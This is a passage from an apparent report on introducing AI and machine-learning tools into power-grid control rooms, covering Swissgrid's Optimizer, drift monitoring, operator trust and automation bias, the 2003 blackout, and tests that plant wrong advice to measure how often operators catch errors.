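On the morning of 3 February, Switzerland activated more than 200 MW each of secondary and tertiary energy, in opposite directions. The average imbalance was only 86 MW, yet the imbalance price exceeded €3,000 per MWh. ElCom asks how far the Optimizer acted unfavourably and recommends developing it further to reduce opposing activations.

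On 2 March the weather changed abruptly. Solar output was below forecast until about 1 p.m. and then rose above it, but the orders for extra tertiary energy continued. Switzerland then had a surplus, and secondary control had to remove about 300 MW of it. ElCom thinks the Optimizer could have contributed. Some tertiary orders run for a full hour, so even a tool that detected the change immediately could not have cancelled them all.

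The third case, on 6 September, produced the highest imbalance price of the year, €6,826 per MWh. France was drawing on 400 MW of Swiss tertiary reserves under an emergency arrangement while Switzerland also needed tertiary energy. Their combined demand reached the most expensive offers. ElCom points out that if the Optimizer does not account for such foreign calls when it chooses tertiary over secondary energy, it adds costs that its objective does not include.

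It is unclear whether the automatic version was in control on the first two days, because Swissgrid was still introducing it. The cases still show what the early stages would have missed. Replay might have caught the late reaction to the weather, but only if it reproduced the fixed duration of the orders. The September price depended on how much tertiary energy Switzerland ordered. Shadow running would therefore have revealed it only if someone had recalculated the market price with the tool's orders included.

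### More cautious trials

Other companies have mostly limited their tools to advising operators. According to idw, a German science news service, three large German distribution operators were evaluating an AI assistant for grid operation in 2025. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, recommends that qualified staff keep the final decision for now, even as the use of AI grows.

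The American grid operator PJM reached a similar position on load shedding. During a 2022 windstorm, it had to order a utility to disconnect customers in advance because of the risk of cascading outages. Sixteen lines or other elements were out of service at once, but PJM's tools and procedures are designed for one contingency and one overloaded element at a time. Researchers later developed a method that calculates the smallest load reduction needed and uses machine learning to suggest which feeders to disconnect. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the tests succeeded, but that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM issued it. A mistake in such a plan would black out the wrong neighbourhood, whereas a mistake by the Optimizer usually costs money, which partly explains why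 the two companies chose differently.

The Intelligent Gas Grid, a British project, lacked examples of abnormal conditions in its training data. In OGN's interview, Graham Faiz of DNV, which worked on the project's assurance, describes a model that learns what normal readings look like and alerts staff when new ones deviate too far. Field trials then show whether an alert corresponds to a physical problem, and developers retrain the model on the results. This is a sensible way to obtain the missing data, but checking only the alerts reveals false alarms but not missed problems, so crews would also have to inspect some places where the model raised no alert.

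Faiz gives no results from the project. He says an AI system should be given control only if it is bounded, stable, monitored and open to human override, with clear accountability and suitable data. Few engineers would object to these conditions, but a company still has to decide how stable the system must be.

### Test environments that operators lack

A tool needs to run in a realistic environment before it reaches a control room. Cremer and colleagues base their roadmap on a survey of about 110 experts, of whom 52 per cent worked for system operators or utilities, 22 per cent for vendors and 26 per cent in universities. The answers date from 2022 and 2023. CIGRE appears to have used the same survey for its report on machine learning, so the roadmap and the report do not count as independent evidence.

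Half of the respondents had experienced scattered interest and isolated prototypes in their organisations, without a common plan. In addition:

- 65 per cent named poor data, or missing links between data sources, as a barrier.
- 40 per cent had found it difficult to connect new tools to existing systems.
- 40 per cent had struggled to standardise access to data.

Problems matching data between systems can ruin a trial even when the model is good. The same transformer may be listed as "T2" in one system and "Northfield B" in another. A developer can match the two names by hand for a prototype, but live operation needs automatic matching that stays correct whenever the network changes.

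Cremer and colleagues recommend shared test facilities, with the cost split among several operators, and internal ones for the final checks before deployment. Reluctance to share data is also an obstacle. Only 30 per cent of respondents would contribute data to joint work, and half of those would want it anonymised. Their caution is understandable because a detailed network model would also be useful to an attacker.

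Some of this infrastructure is now under construction. Bessa's *AINETUS* presents an open-source platform from the AI4REALNET project that combines Grid2Op with a screen that shows operators an AI assistant's suggestions. The project planned to integrate the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to work with AI-EFFECT, a European testing facility. One component tries to predict when the assistant is about to fail, which could signal when to hand control back early. But the platform inherits Grid2Op's limits, so it can test how people and software work together but not how a real network would respond within seconds.

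### Watching for drift

A tool that was accurate at launch may become less so. Drift monitoring compares its recent inputs and errors with those from its tests. Suppose a fault-location tool named the wrong section in 2 per cent of test cases, and now advises on 100 faults a month. About two errors a month are normal, and the company raises an alarm at six or more:

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Average wait for an alarm |
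|---|---|---|
| 2% (no drift) | 1.5% | 65 months |
| 4% | 21% | 5 months |
| 6% | 56% | 2 months |

The tool could therefore make twice as many errors as before for nearly half a year without an alarm. Lowering the threshold to five errors would shorten that wait to just under three months but produce a false alarm about every 20 months. The company also needs to know each fault's true location, so late repair reports delay any alarm further.

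Counting errors is too slow a way to detect a decline in accuracy on the rarest and most dangerous cases. If 50 faults a year leave a conductor on the ground and the tool gets 1 in 100 of them wrong, it makes one such error every two years on average, and a doubling of that rate would go unnoticed for a long time. The company has to rely on indirect signs, such as more missing readings, a different mix of fault types, or more cases where the tool gives no answer. These can appear within days, but they show only that conditions have changed, and someone then has to check whether the tool's answers have got worse.

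Change can also come from outside the network. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by 10.4 per cent on average. Walter and colleagues note that a model's gradual decline is harder to deal with than a sudden break, because it is hard to tell when to retrain the model or fall back on another system. Setting thresholds for these decisions in advance at least means that nobody has to devise them during a busy shift.

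### Models without a keeper

Several of PJM's experiments failed because nobody was assigned to look after them. In 2019 PJM formed a machine-learning team of volunteers who also kept their normal jobs. They built a model to forecast the net flow of power between PJM and its neighbours, and it performed exceptionally well on some of the connections. PJM planned to put the model into production but dropped it because there were no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it.

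Another model looked for unusual bids in one of PJM's financial markets after a participant defaulted. Changes in the market data soon made its charts inaccurate, and volunteers could not keep up with the corrections. PJM also had no procedure for handling the unusual bids the model found. Even an excellent drift alarm would have helped little, because no one was available to respond to it.

A third project analysed the text of outage requests to identify those that involved switching on new equipment. The text had to be prepared differently for each company that submitted requests, and PJM left the identification to people. Replay on a fixed data set doesn't reveal how much work this takes, because the data is prepared only once. In live operation, the preparation has to be redone whenever a company changes its form. The criteria for leaving the replay stage should therefore include an estimate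 of yearly maintenance hours and the names of the staff who will supply them.

### Retraining and updates

A retrained model needs new evidence, and a lower error count is not enough. Suppose a retrained fault tool and its predecessor both run on the same 500 past faults. The old version makes 20 errors and the new one makes 10, which looks like a clear improvement. But the new version may have corrected 16 of the old errors and introduced 6 of its own. If those 6 all involve fallen conductors, the company should reject it. Reviewers therefore need to look at each case where the two versions disagree, and then run the new version in shadow beside the old one. (The old version's live errors are a fair comparison, because both versions receive the same inputs.)

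Cremer and colleagues likewise treat retraining after user feedback as a return from level 9 to level 7. How far back a tool should go depends on the change. A tool with new weights but the same inputs may need only replay and a few weeks of shadow running. A tool that takes a new kind of input, or is permitted to take a new kind of action, should go through the full sequence.

All of this requires version records. For each output, the company should be able to recover the exact model, its settings, its training data, the inputs it received and the network map, as well as what the operator did next. Swissgrid could then answer ElCom's question about 3 February by running that morning's inputs through the version in use at the time. The records should also cover the open-source packages a tool depends on, because Cremer and colleagues warn that frequent updates to these are hard to manage.

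Change control is especially demanding at Swissgrid. The job advertisement describes short release cycles and modules that depend on one another, with each engineer tracking the gains and losses from their module in live operation. Measuring each module's effect in francs is good practice, but a better forecast can make the whole system worse if another module has learned to compensate for the old forecast's errors. Each release therefore needs a test of all the modules together.

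Vendors may also update a model without the customer noticing. Faiz advises attaching the safety claims to the whole system instead of to one product, and demanding the same evidence for every version and supplier. He also considers prompt security patches essential, but weeks of shadow running would delay them. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring the vendor to deliver security patches separately from changes to the model. The customer can then install a patch after a short test that the outputs are unchanged, and hold back a new model until it has passed the full set of tests. The customer has good reason to insist on this term, since Faiz expects liability for harm to fall first on whoever authorised the deployment.

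### Returning to manual operation

Every stage after shadow running needs a procedure for withdrawing the tool, and staff have to practise it. When an automatic tool stops, an operator must find out which of its orders are still being carried out, assess the current state of the network and resume a task they may not have done for months. Drills should measure how long this takes and how well the operator performs the task over the following hour. Some drills should take place on difficult days, because tools tend to fail in unusual conditions.

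The manual method does not have to perform as well as the tool. Swissgrid says that balancing in real time is too complex for people to analyse, so a practical fallback would be a simple rule that keeps the network balanced at a higher cost. The company should write that rule down while it still employs people who remember the old way of working.

Planned manual periods can also supply evidence that shadow running cannot. If Swissgrid switched the Optimizer off during randomly chosen half-days and compared the costs with those of other half-days, it would learn how much the tool saves, because the random choice would average out differences in prices and weather. The comparison would take many months, since so much of the cost arises in a few extreme quarter-hours, but each half-day without the tool would also serve as a drill for the control room.

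## How operators come to trust or distrust a tool

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish between what people think of a tool, what they do with it, and how good it is. The Optimizer's low usage rate at Swissgrid, for example, did not show whether operators distrusted it or were just too busy to use it.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the belief that a technology will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and complex. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) use this definition in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. Reliance is behaviour, such as carrying out a recommendation without checking it. Reliability is a property of the tool, such as the share of its answers that are right for a given kind of fault.

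An operator with 40 alarms on the screen may follow advice they distrust because they have no time to work out an alternative. A trust questionnaire therefore can't replace a record of what operators did. It can't replace an accuracy test either. Wenskovitch and colleagues point out that their questionnaire measures perceived reliability, which may differ from the system's actual performance.

Trust is calibrated when an operator's reliance on a tool matches how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Suppose a fault-location tool names the right section for 98 per cent of ordinary faults but only 70 per cent of the dangerous faults that leave a conductor on the ground. An engineer working alone is right for 90 per cent of ordinary faults and 80 per cent of dangerous ones, and 1 fault in 20 is dangerous. Over all faults, the tool is right 96.6 per cent of the time and the engineer 89.5 per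 cent, so an engineer who knows only the averages will always follow the tool, even on the dangerous faults, where the engineer is right more often.

An engineer with calibrated trust would follow the tool on ordinary faults and work without it when a caller reports a fallen conductor. This raises the overall score by only half a point, to 97.1 per cent, but it cuts wrong answers about fallen conductors from 30 to 20 per cent. Lee and See use "misuse" for inappropriate reliance, such as following this tool on fallen conductors, and "disuse" for rejecting a capable tool, such as ignoring this one on all other faults.

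### How experience shapes trust

Hoff and Bashir, whose review Wenskovitch and colleagues also draw on, divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with a system. An operator may trust automation in general but distrust it during storms, and distrust one particular tool because it crashed twice last winter.

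Learned trust usually grows as people use a system that behaves predictably, and falls when they see it fail. In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants' trust dropped when a pump developed a fault, then recovered only gradually.

Personal experience is a poor guide to rare errors. Suppose 20 engineers share the 1,000 faults a year on which the feeder tool advises, so that each sees 50. If the tool is wrong 1 time in 100, an engineer has a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no mistake in the first year. Each engineer sees only two or three faults a year with a conductor on the ground. At the same error rate, an engineer would meet a dangerous mistake about once in 40 years, and most would retire without seeing one. Another engineer might see two harmless mistakes in the first month and stop trusting the tool on equally little evidence.

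Some mistakes also stay hidden. If the tool recommends a bad topology action and no further outage follows, the operator will remember it as good advice. A company can correct for these problems by showing its staff the combined record from all shifts, with separate figures for each kind of fault.

Trust can also form before anyone has used the tool. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making*, a student thesis from Aalborg University (2026), concludes this from interviews with two energy practitioners and an AI security researcher. Three interviews are very little evidence, but the idea is plausible because operators have usually been through several earlier software projects.

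### The Nordic questionnaire

The best recent evidence on how transmission operators regard their tools is a questionnaire answered by 15 Nordic grid operators, reported in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026). Svensson's thesis, *Being in Control* (2025), describes what appears to be the same survey in more detail.

The questionnaire had 20 questions. Some were open questions about how the work had changed and how the operators wanted it to change. For others, respondents rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. The respondents included staff who balance supply and demand, carry out switching, analyse the network's limits or oversee the shift. The table shows numbers of people, calculated from the thesis's percentages.

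| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automated tools will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| My tasks will change as they arrive | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| I am optimistic about them | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My support tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current support tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

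Twelve of the 15 expected more automation to make their work more efficient, and nine were dissatisfied with the tools they had, so at least six held both views. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, these operators seem to have fairly high dispositional trust in automation and low learned trust in the tools they have used.

Respondents' comments support this reading. They complained of too many tools, old systems, and new ones that arrived with bugs and little training. One described frustration when complicated systems "spit out the wrong answers" or stop working just when staff rely on them. This respondent thought operators would accept more automation if it were more reliable. Several still considered automation unavoidable. The Nordic market was moving from hourly to quarter-hourly settlement, and one balancing engineer wrote that staff could not repeat their current manual work every 15 minutes.

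Fifteen respondents are too few for precise percentages. Even in a random sample, 9 optimists out of 15 would be consistent with anything from about 32 to 84 per cent of all operators being optimistic. This sample was not random. A contact person at each company passed on the questionnaire, some contacts never replied, and nobody knows how many operators received it. People with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer. Svensson argues that the consistency of the answers strengthens their validity, but respondents who share an employer or a recent software project could agree without representing other operators.

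The answers are also older than the article, since the thesis dates from May 2025 and one respondent was still waiting for a new balancing model to start that year. Most of the tools respondents discussed were balancing, alarm and capacity-calculation software, and there is no sign that these used a learned model. The survey is useful evidence of why experienced staff hesitate, but it does not show how common each view is or how operators behave when a machine-learning tool advises them.

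### Why operators reject advice

False alarms are the best-understood cause of distrust. As the earlier calculation for fault detectors showed, a detector that appears very accurate can be wrong in 99 alarms out of 100. People then respond late or not at all, even when an alarm is real. Most of the evidence for this "cry wolf" effect comes from aviation and hospitals. One respondent in the Nordic survey described a related problem, that the alarm system gives "the same priority for a large number of events", which leaves operators unsure what to react to.

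If a tool advises an operator to split a substation without giving a reason, the operator can either accept the advice on faith or redo the analysis, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes how GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, to limit both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is a sensible design, but in laboratory experiments outside the power industry, explanations have sometimes made people more willing to accept a wrong answer.

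Operators also reject advice that conflicts with what they know about their own network. Suppose a tool recommends opening a switch that jammed last week because the maintenance record has not yet been added to the tool's database. The operator is right to refuse, and will probably doubt the next recommendation too. One Nordic respondent wrote that support tools are generally designed for a different power system and lack good features for managing congestion and monitoring reserves. Another said that the actual users have little say in the final product. Nobody appears to have measured how often operators reject advice because of local knowledge, although a company could find out by asking them for a short reason each time.

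Even good advice adds to an operator's work if it appears on another screen. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), a paper from the Dutch-German transmission operator TenneT and Delft University of Technology, describes how grid operators increasingly need information from separate systems. A Nordic respondent considered it a problem to add new tools without working out how they should function together. An operator who ignores a tool for this reason may not doubt its accuracy, so a more accurate model would not help.

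Personal accountability also makes operators more cautious. If the result is bad, operators who followed the written procedure can cite it in their defence, while those who followed a tool they cannot explain have to answer for its mistake. This argument comes mainly from medicine, where doctors face the same choice, and direct evidence from control rooms on how strongly accountability affects reliance is hard to find. Operators still have good reason to ask, before a tool goes live, who will be responsible if they follow bad advice or reject good advice.

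### When checking becomes routine

The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have studied it mostly in flight simulators, where pilots have followed a wrong computer message that their instruments contradicted. It affects experienced people as well as beginners.

In the human-factors analysis of its 2024 white paper on AI in control rooms, NERC insists that the operator have the final say, but warns that approval can become routine. That risk considerably weakens the safeguard, because a final say protects the network only if the operator has the time, the information and a reason to say no.

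Suppose a tool makes 20 proposals a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A harmful proposal then appears about once every 50 days, and each of five shift teams sees one about once every 250 days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. Operators may miss the harmful proposal because it is so rare, just as people who search X-ray images for weapons in airport security research miss a larger share of them when weapons are very rare.

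Workload also tempts staff to check less. One Nordic analyst wrote that staff double-check everything, and wanted to automate many processes so that, in a perfect world, they would calculate once and trust the result. Some of those checks are probably a waste of time, but a safety case that counts on the engineer to stop 49 out of 50 dangerous mistakes depends on this kind of checking. Before it removes any checks, the company needs to know which ones have ever caught an error.

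Automation can also weaken an operator's grasp of the network, which psychologists call situation awareness. Endsley's standard description has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Operators practise all three continuously when they balance a network by hand. If they watch software do it instead, they may see the same numbers but be slow to realise that the numbers no longer make sense.

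In 1983, Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that designers automate the routine work and leave people the rare, difficult cases, for which they now get less practice. If balancing software returns control to operators in 1 quarter-hour out of 1,000, this happens about every ten days. Each of five shift teams, which before automation did the task throughout every shift, then has to take over only about once every seven weeks.

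Svensson also interviewed 18 people from transmission, hydroelectric and nuclear power, and many of them feared this. One, from a transmission company, expected staff to withdraw from everyday work and then have to step in without support when something went wrong. Interviewees also thought that operators who were not actively controlling the system would take longer to notice a problem. These are expectations, and the stronger evidence comes from other fields. Research that Wenskovitch and colleagues cite found that automation errors have the worst consequences when the level of automation is highest.

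Moving to quarter-hourly balancing makes the difficulty worse. If the balancing engineer is right that staff cannot do the work by hand every 15 minutes, the old manual method is not a realistic fallback, however much they practise it.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal by Marot and colleagues for an assistant that warns the operator in advance when its confidence in its own action is low. The operator would then have time to study the network before taking over, but an overconfident assistant would give no warning.

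### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The best-documented case of misplaced reliance in an electricity control room involved conventional software rather than machine learning. At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm function failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the failure triggered no warning. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), operators received no new alarms after that, and took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect that the alarm processor had stopped.

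According to BTW Media's reconstruction, based on the official inquiry, the network stayed within its operating limits for most of the first hour. The first 345 kV line to fail after touching a tree went out at 15:05:41, and two more high-voltage lines followed. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reports that investigators found operators were unaware of all three losses because the alarm was dead, and "took no action" that might have contained the outage. About an hour after the first loss, the failures spread beyond anyone's control, and 50 million people lost power.

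FirstEnergy's operators treated the lack of alarms as a sign that the network was healthy, despite evidence to the contrary. At about 14:30 a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line between the two companies that had briefly tripped. The FirstEnergy operator had seen no alarm for it and dismissed the report. This is a clear case of automation bias, although he relied on the absence of an alarm rather than on something the system displayed.

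The lack of alarms could have been a clue that the alarm system had failed. If a control room normally receives 20 routine alarms an hour, arriving at random, the chance of none in 15 minutes is e⁻⁵, or less than 1 in 100, and the chance of none in 90 minutes is practically zero. Real alarms come in clusters, so quiet spells are more common than this, but 90 minutes without one should still have looked odd. People are bad at noticing that something has failed to happen, so software should do it for them, usually by sending a test alarm through the whole system every minute or so and having a separate program warn staff if it does not arrive.

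NERC called the operators "complicit" because they did not recognise the failure. The word is harsh, because their own software had given them no sign of it. In practice, accountability can mean that an operator is blamed for relying on a tool that everyone in the room relied on. An operator who remembers this case has good reason to want independent evidence before trusting a new tool.

The alarm failure was one of several causes of the blackout. BTW Media warns against reducing a long chain of failures in planning, maintenance, monitoring and coordination to one faulty application. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented, and its first demand was for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports the finding that FirstEnergy could have stopped the cascade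 by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. However, operators would not have done this without knowing about the overload.

A learned tool can fail in a way that is harder to notice than a stopped alarm processor, which a test alarm will reveal. A neural network that receives an out-of-date map of the grid keeps producing recommendations at the normal rate and in the normal format, so a test that only checks whether it is running will not detect the fault.

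### Whether distrust is an obstacle

Many developers treat operators' distrust as a barrier to remove. Wenskovitch and colleagues at PNNL write that control-room work culture tends to stifle innovation, though they accept that people with such critical duties need reliable tools. DNV's *Digital trust key to scaling artificial intelligence safely in energy networks* attributes slow adoption to gaps in confidence. Some operators agree about the culture, including a Nordic analyst who called the industry very conservative and slow to adapt.

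This view has some force, since disuse means that customers wait longer for power and companies pay for expensive reserves that a good forecast would have avoided. Distrust of old tools can also carry over to a good new one. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder found that past experience of tool overload and outdated systems contributed to operators' hesitation about automation.

Much of operators' recorded distrust seems reasonable given the evidence. An engineer on duty in the Nordic survey wrote that tools are usually not fully tested when they go into production, and that training is sometimes learning by doing. An operator who has seen this several times has good reason to expect bugs in the next tool. Vendors of machine-learning tools have so far given operators little reason to expect otherwise, because most published accuracy figures come from simulated faults or simulated grids. The claim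 that distrust is a cultural problem has weaker support. Wenskovitch and colleagues take it from earlier literature, and their own pilot study of a neural network that recommends responses to contingencies had one participant.

A company can find out which explanation fits its own staff. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5 per cent of its recommendations, and engineers review 100 that operators rejected. If about 5 were wrong, the operators were rejecting advice regardless of its quality, and the company is losing the tool's benefits. If 40 were wrong, the operators were catching bad advice, and pressing them to accept more would remove a working safeguard. The reviewers have to judge each recommendation by what was known at the time, and should not know whether the operator accepted it.

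Staff who reject good advice need to see the tool's record and have time to practise with it, but if they are rejecting bad advice, the developers need to fix the tool. Higher trust is not a sensible target in itself in either case, because a company can raise trust with a smoother interface or a confident tone without reducing the tool's error rate.

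## Testing whether operators catch wrong advice

Companies that buy an advisory tool are often reassured that a person makes the final decision. A safety case that relies on this needs evidence of how often operators notice the tool's mistakes, just as it needs evidence for any claim about the model.

If a tool gives wrong advice in 2 per cent of cases and operators miss 40 per cent of those errors, 0.8 per cent of decisions will be wrong (0.02 × 0.4). With 20 recommendations a day, that is about 58 bad decisions a year. A company that assumed operators would miss only 5 per cent of the errors would expect 0.1 per cent of decisions to be wrong, or about 7 a year. Testing the model alone would not reveal the discrepancy, because it does not measure how often operators miss wrong advice.

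The miss rate can also change when the tool does. If the vendor halves the error rate to 1 per cent, operators see fewer mistakes and may check less carefully. If they then miss 80 per cent of those mistakes, 0.8 per cent of decisions still go wrong, and the better model has not improved safety. A company therefore has to measure the miss rate again after a major update.

Older industries rely only modestly on people as a safeguard. In process plants, engineers usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm stops at most 9 in 10 hazardous events, and only if there is enough time and the alarm is independent of the original failure. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator gives a similar miss rate, about 1 in 10, for someone who checks another person's routine work with written instructions. The feeder tool's safety case allowed the engineer and the other safeguards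 together to miss only 1 dangerous mistake in 50. The engineer alone is unlikely to achieve that, so most such safety cases also need automatic checks.

### GridOptions at TenneT

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version of TenneT's congestion-planning tool, which covers part of the Dutch 110 kV network, with nine controllable substations. It works in four steps:

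1. It calculates the flows for every permitted layout at each time step of the next day, with all lines in service and after each outage, using the DC approximation.
2. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for longest.
3. It links these layouts into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost that rises with line loading, the amount of switching and the complexity of the layouts. The software finds the cheapest plans, then repeats the search with many different weightings of those costs.
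4. It groups similar plans, picks 20 to 30 that differ from one another, and recalculates their flows with the full AC equations.

The operator sees a table showing, for each plan and hour, the highest line loading and how many substations need switching. One plan may remove every overload but need several rounds of switching, while another needs only one round but leaves a slight overload in one hour. Fairly simple plans often lower the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

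Running all four steps every evening would take too long, and operators would have to study unfamiliar plans each day. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which it reviews with the operators about once a month. The software recalculates only the flows each day. TenneT calls the tool AI-based, but the first version contains no learned model, and the developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later.

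Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time in the control room. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Average score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

The researchers measured task success by giving each operator 11 small tasks and noting whether they completed each one alone, with help or not at all. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. The usability and workload scores come from only three operators. The researchers had picked two of them for their excellent results in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the scores.

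These are good results for the interface, and eight people are enough to find its common faults. If a feature confuses a third of users, there is a 96 per cent chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) that it will confuse at least one of eight. The substation drawings were such a feature in this test.

Viebahn and colleagues write that no test included a situation in which the tool gave a less than ideal solution. An operator who would approve any solution and one who would catch every bad one could both have scored 100 for task success, so the share of bad solutions that operators would miss could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The trust score doesn't narrow that range, because two people with moderate trust may check solutions very differently.

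In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, in which they open a substation drawing to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. This saves time with a familiar plan. A further test should examine it, though, because the drawing is where operators would notice that someone had revised the plan since they last used it or had entered it wrongly.

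The workload score of 0 also shows that the test was far less demanding than a busy evening. Viebahn and colleagues expect operators to check the tool more when they have so little to do, and think the results might differ in a stressful situation.

### The neural-network adviser at PNNL

PNNL's prototype ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool) uses a neural network. When the loss of a line or transformer would push the grid beyond its limits, ACAT displays a list of remedial steps, such as moving generation or shedding load. Wenskovitch and colleagues tested it in a replica control room with a simulated 118-bus grid. The only participant worked through seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, never seeing the same scenario twice in a day. He had an operations manual throughout.

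The researchers measured how long the participant took, how much he changed the grid (the action penalty) and how far the grid still exceeded its limits afterwards (the system penalty). He also rated his trust and workload after each trial, and a sensor harness recorded his heartbeat, which becomes more regular under mental strain.

ACAT brought no clear benefit. The participant took longer with it in four of the seven scenarios and made larger changes to the grid in four. In one of the three scenarios where he was faster, he had solved the problem from memory. He usually removed every violation with or without the tool. In five scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the manual.

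He had good reasons to distrust ACAT. It recommended load shedding too often, although he solved every scenario without shedding load, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations. It also identified places by bus number, which operators would have to translate into substation names. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) add in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* that he often disregarded the advice. He was a research engineer who had worked for several utilities, not a serving operator.

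An experienced person did reject poor advice in this study, but it can't provide a miss rate because nobody had decided beforehand which recommendations were wrong. Advice to cut off customers is also easy to recognise as a last resort, so rejecting it is an easier test than catching a wrong recommendation that looks routine.

One trial shows why researchers should measure decisions as well as opinions. The participant found a solution in the study software that removed every violation. When he carried it out on the simulated live grid, he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the rest would be enough, but violations remained. He gave his own performance the top score in every scenario.

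A later paper, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), reports that a person with the recommender matched or beat the person alone on one measure of control actions in 57 per cent of scenarios, and beat the tool alone in 83 per cent, which correspond to 4 out of 7 and 5 out of 6. The grid is the same and the research team overlaps, so the figures probably come from the same trials or very similar ones and should not count as independent confirmation. Four out of seven is about what chance would produce. The comparison with the tool alone suggests that the person improved on ACAT's advice more than ACAT improved the person's own decisions.

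*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compares people in a larger group, working in a simulated process plant, with and without suggestions from a reinforcement-learning system. Eye tracking from 17 participants in one scenario showed that those with AI support looked more at the suggestion than at the written procedure. They also had fewer alarms and opened fewer plant displays, which the paper interprets as a benefit. That may well be so when the suggestion is right, but if it is wrong, the unopened displays may contain the evidence against it. The paper also found that people with the AI system had difficulty recovering the plant and following the suggestions precisely when alarms flooded in.

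### A test with planted errors

The direct way to measure the miss rate is to plant wrong advice and count how often people act on it. Dratsch and colleagues did this in medicine in 2023, asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to let the radiologists build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

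A control-room test should consist of simulator shifts lasting several hours, with the usual telephone calls and alarms. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, which the company can collect during replay and shadow running. For example, the first version of GridOptions does not include voltage among its objectives, so testers could offer a plan that lowers the loading on every line but pushes one substation's voltage out of range. Operators could see this by checking the energy management system. Each planted error needs evidence that an operator could find in the time available, because the test cannot otherwise show whether operators catch errors that are detectable.

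The hardest choice is how often to plant errors. With 20 recommendations a shift and a realistic error rate of 2 per cent, collecting 60 wrong recommendations takes 150 shifts. An error rate of 10 per cent reduces this to 30 shifts, but operators who keep finding mistakes become suspicious, so the measured miss rate will probably be too low. Testers can reduce this effect by starting with a long run of good advice. They should tell operators beforehand that the tool is sometimes wrong, as it is in service, but not when the errors will occur.

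Testing the effect of time pressure requires a separate comparison, in which half the operators have 15 minutes for a case and the other half have three. The difference between the groups shows how much less often operators catch wrong advice when they are rushed.

The test also needs a comparison without the tool. ACAT's participant solved every scenario both ways, so he could remember earlier solutions. With more people, testers can avoid this by preparing two sets of similar cases. Half the operators use the tool on the first set only and the others on the second set only. Invented results might look like this:

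| | Right decisions with the tool | Right decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the advice is good | 97% | 85% |
| Cases where the advice is wrong | 60% | 80% |

If 2 per cent of the tool's advice is wrong in service, operators using it make the wrong decision in 3.7 per cent of all cases, compared with 15.1 per cent without it. But in the cases where the advice is wrong, operators make twice as many mistakes as they would without the tool, which raises these mistakes from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of all decisions. If these mistakes energise fallen conductors while the others only waste money, the company may have to reject the tool even though it reduces mistakes overall.

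Testers have to report the two rows separately. An operator who accepts every recommendation responds correctly to 98 per cent of them, so a single score would rank that operator above almost any operator who evaluates the advice.

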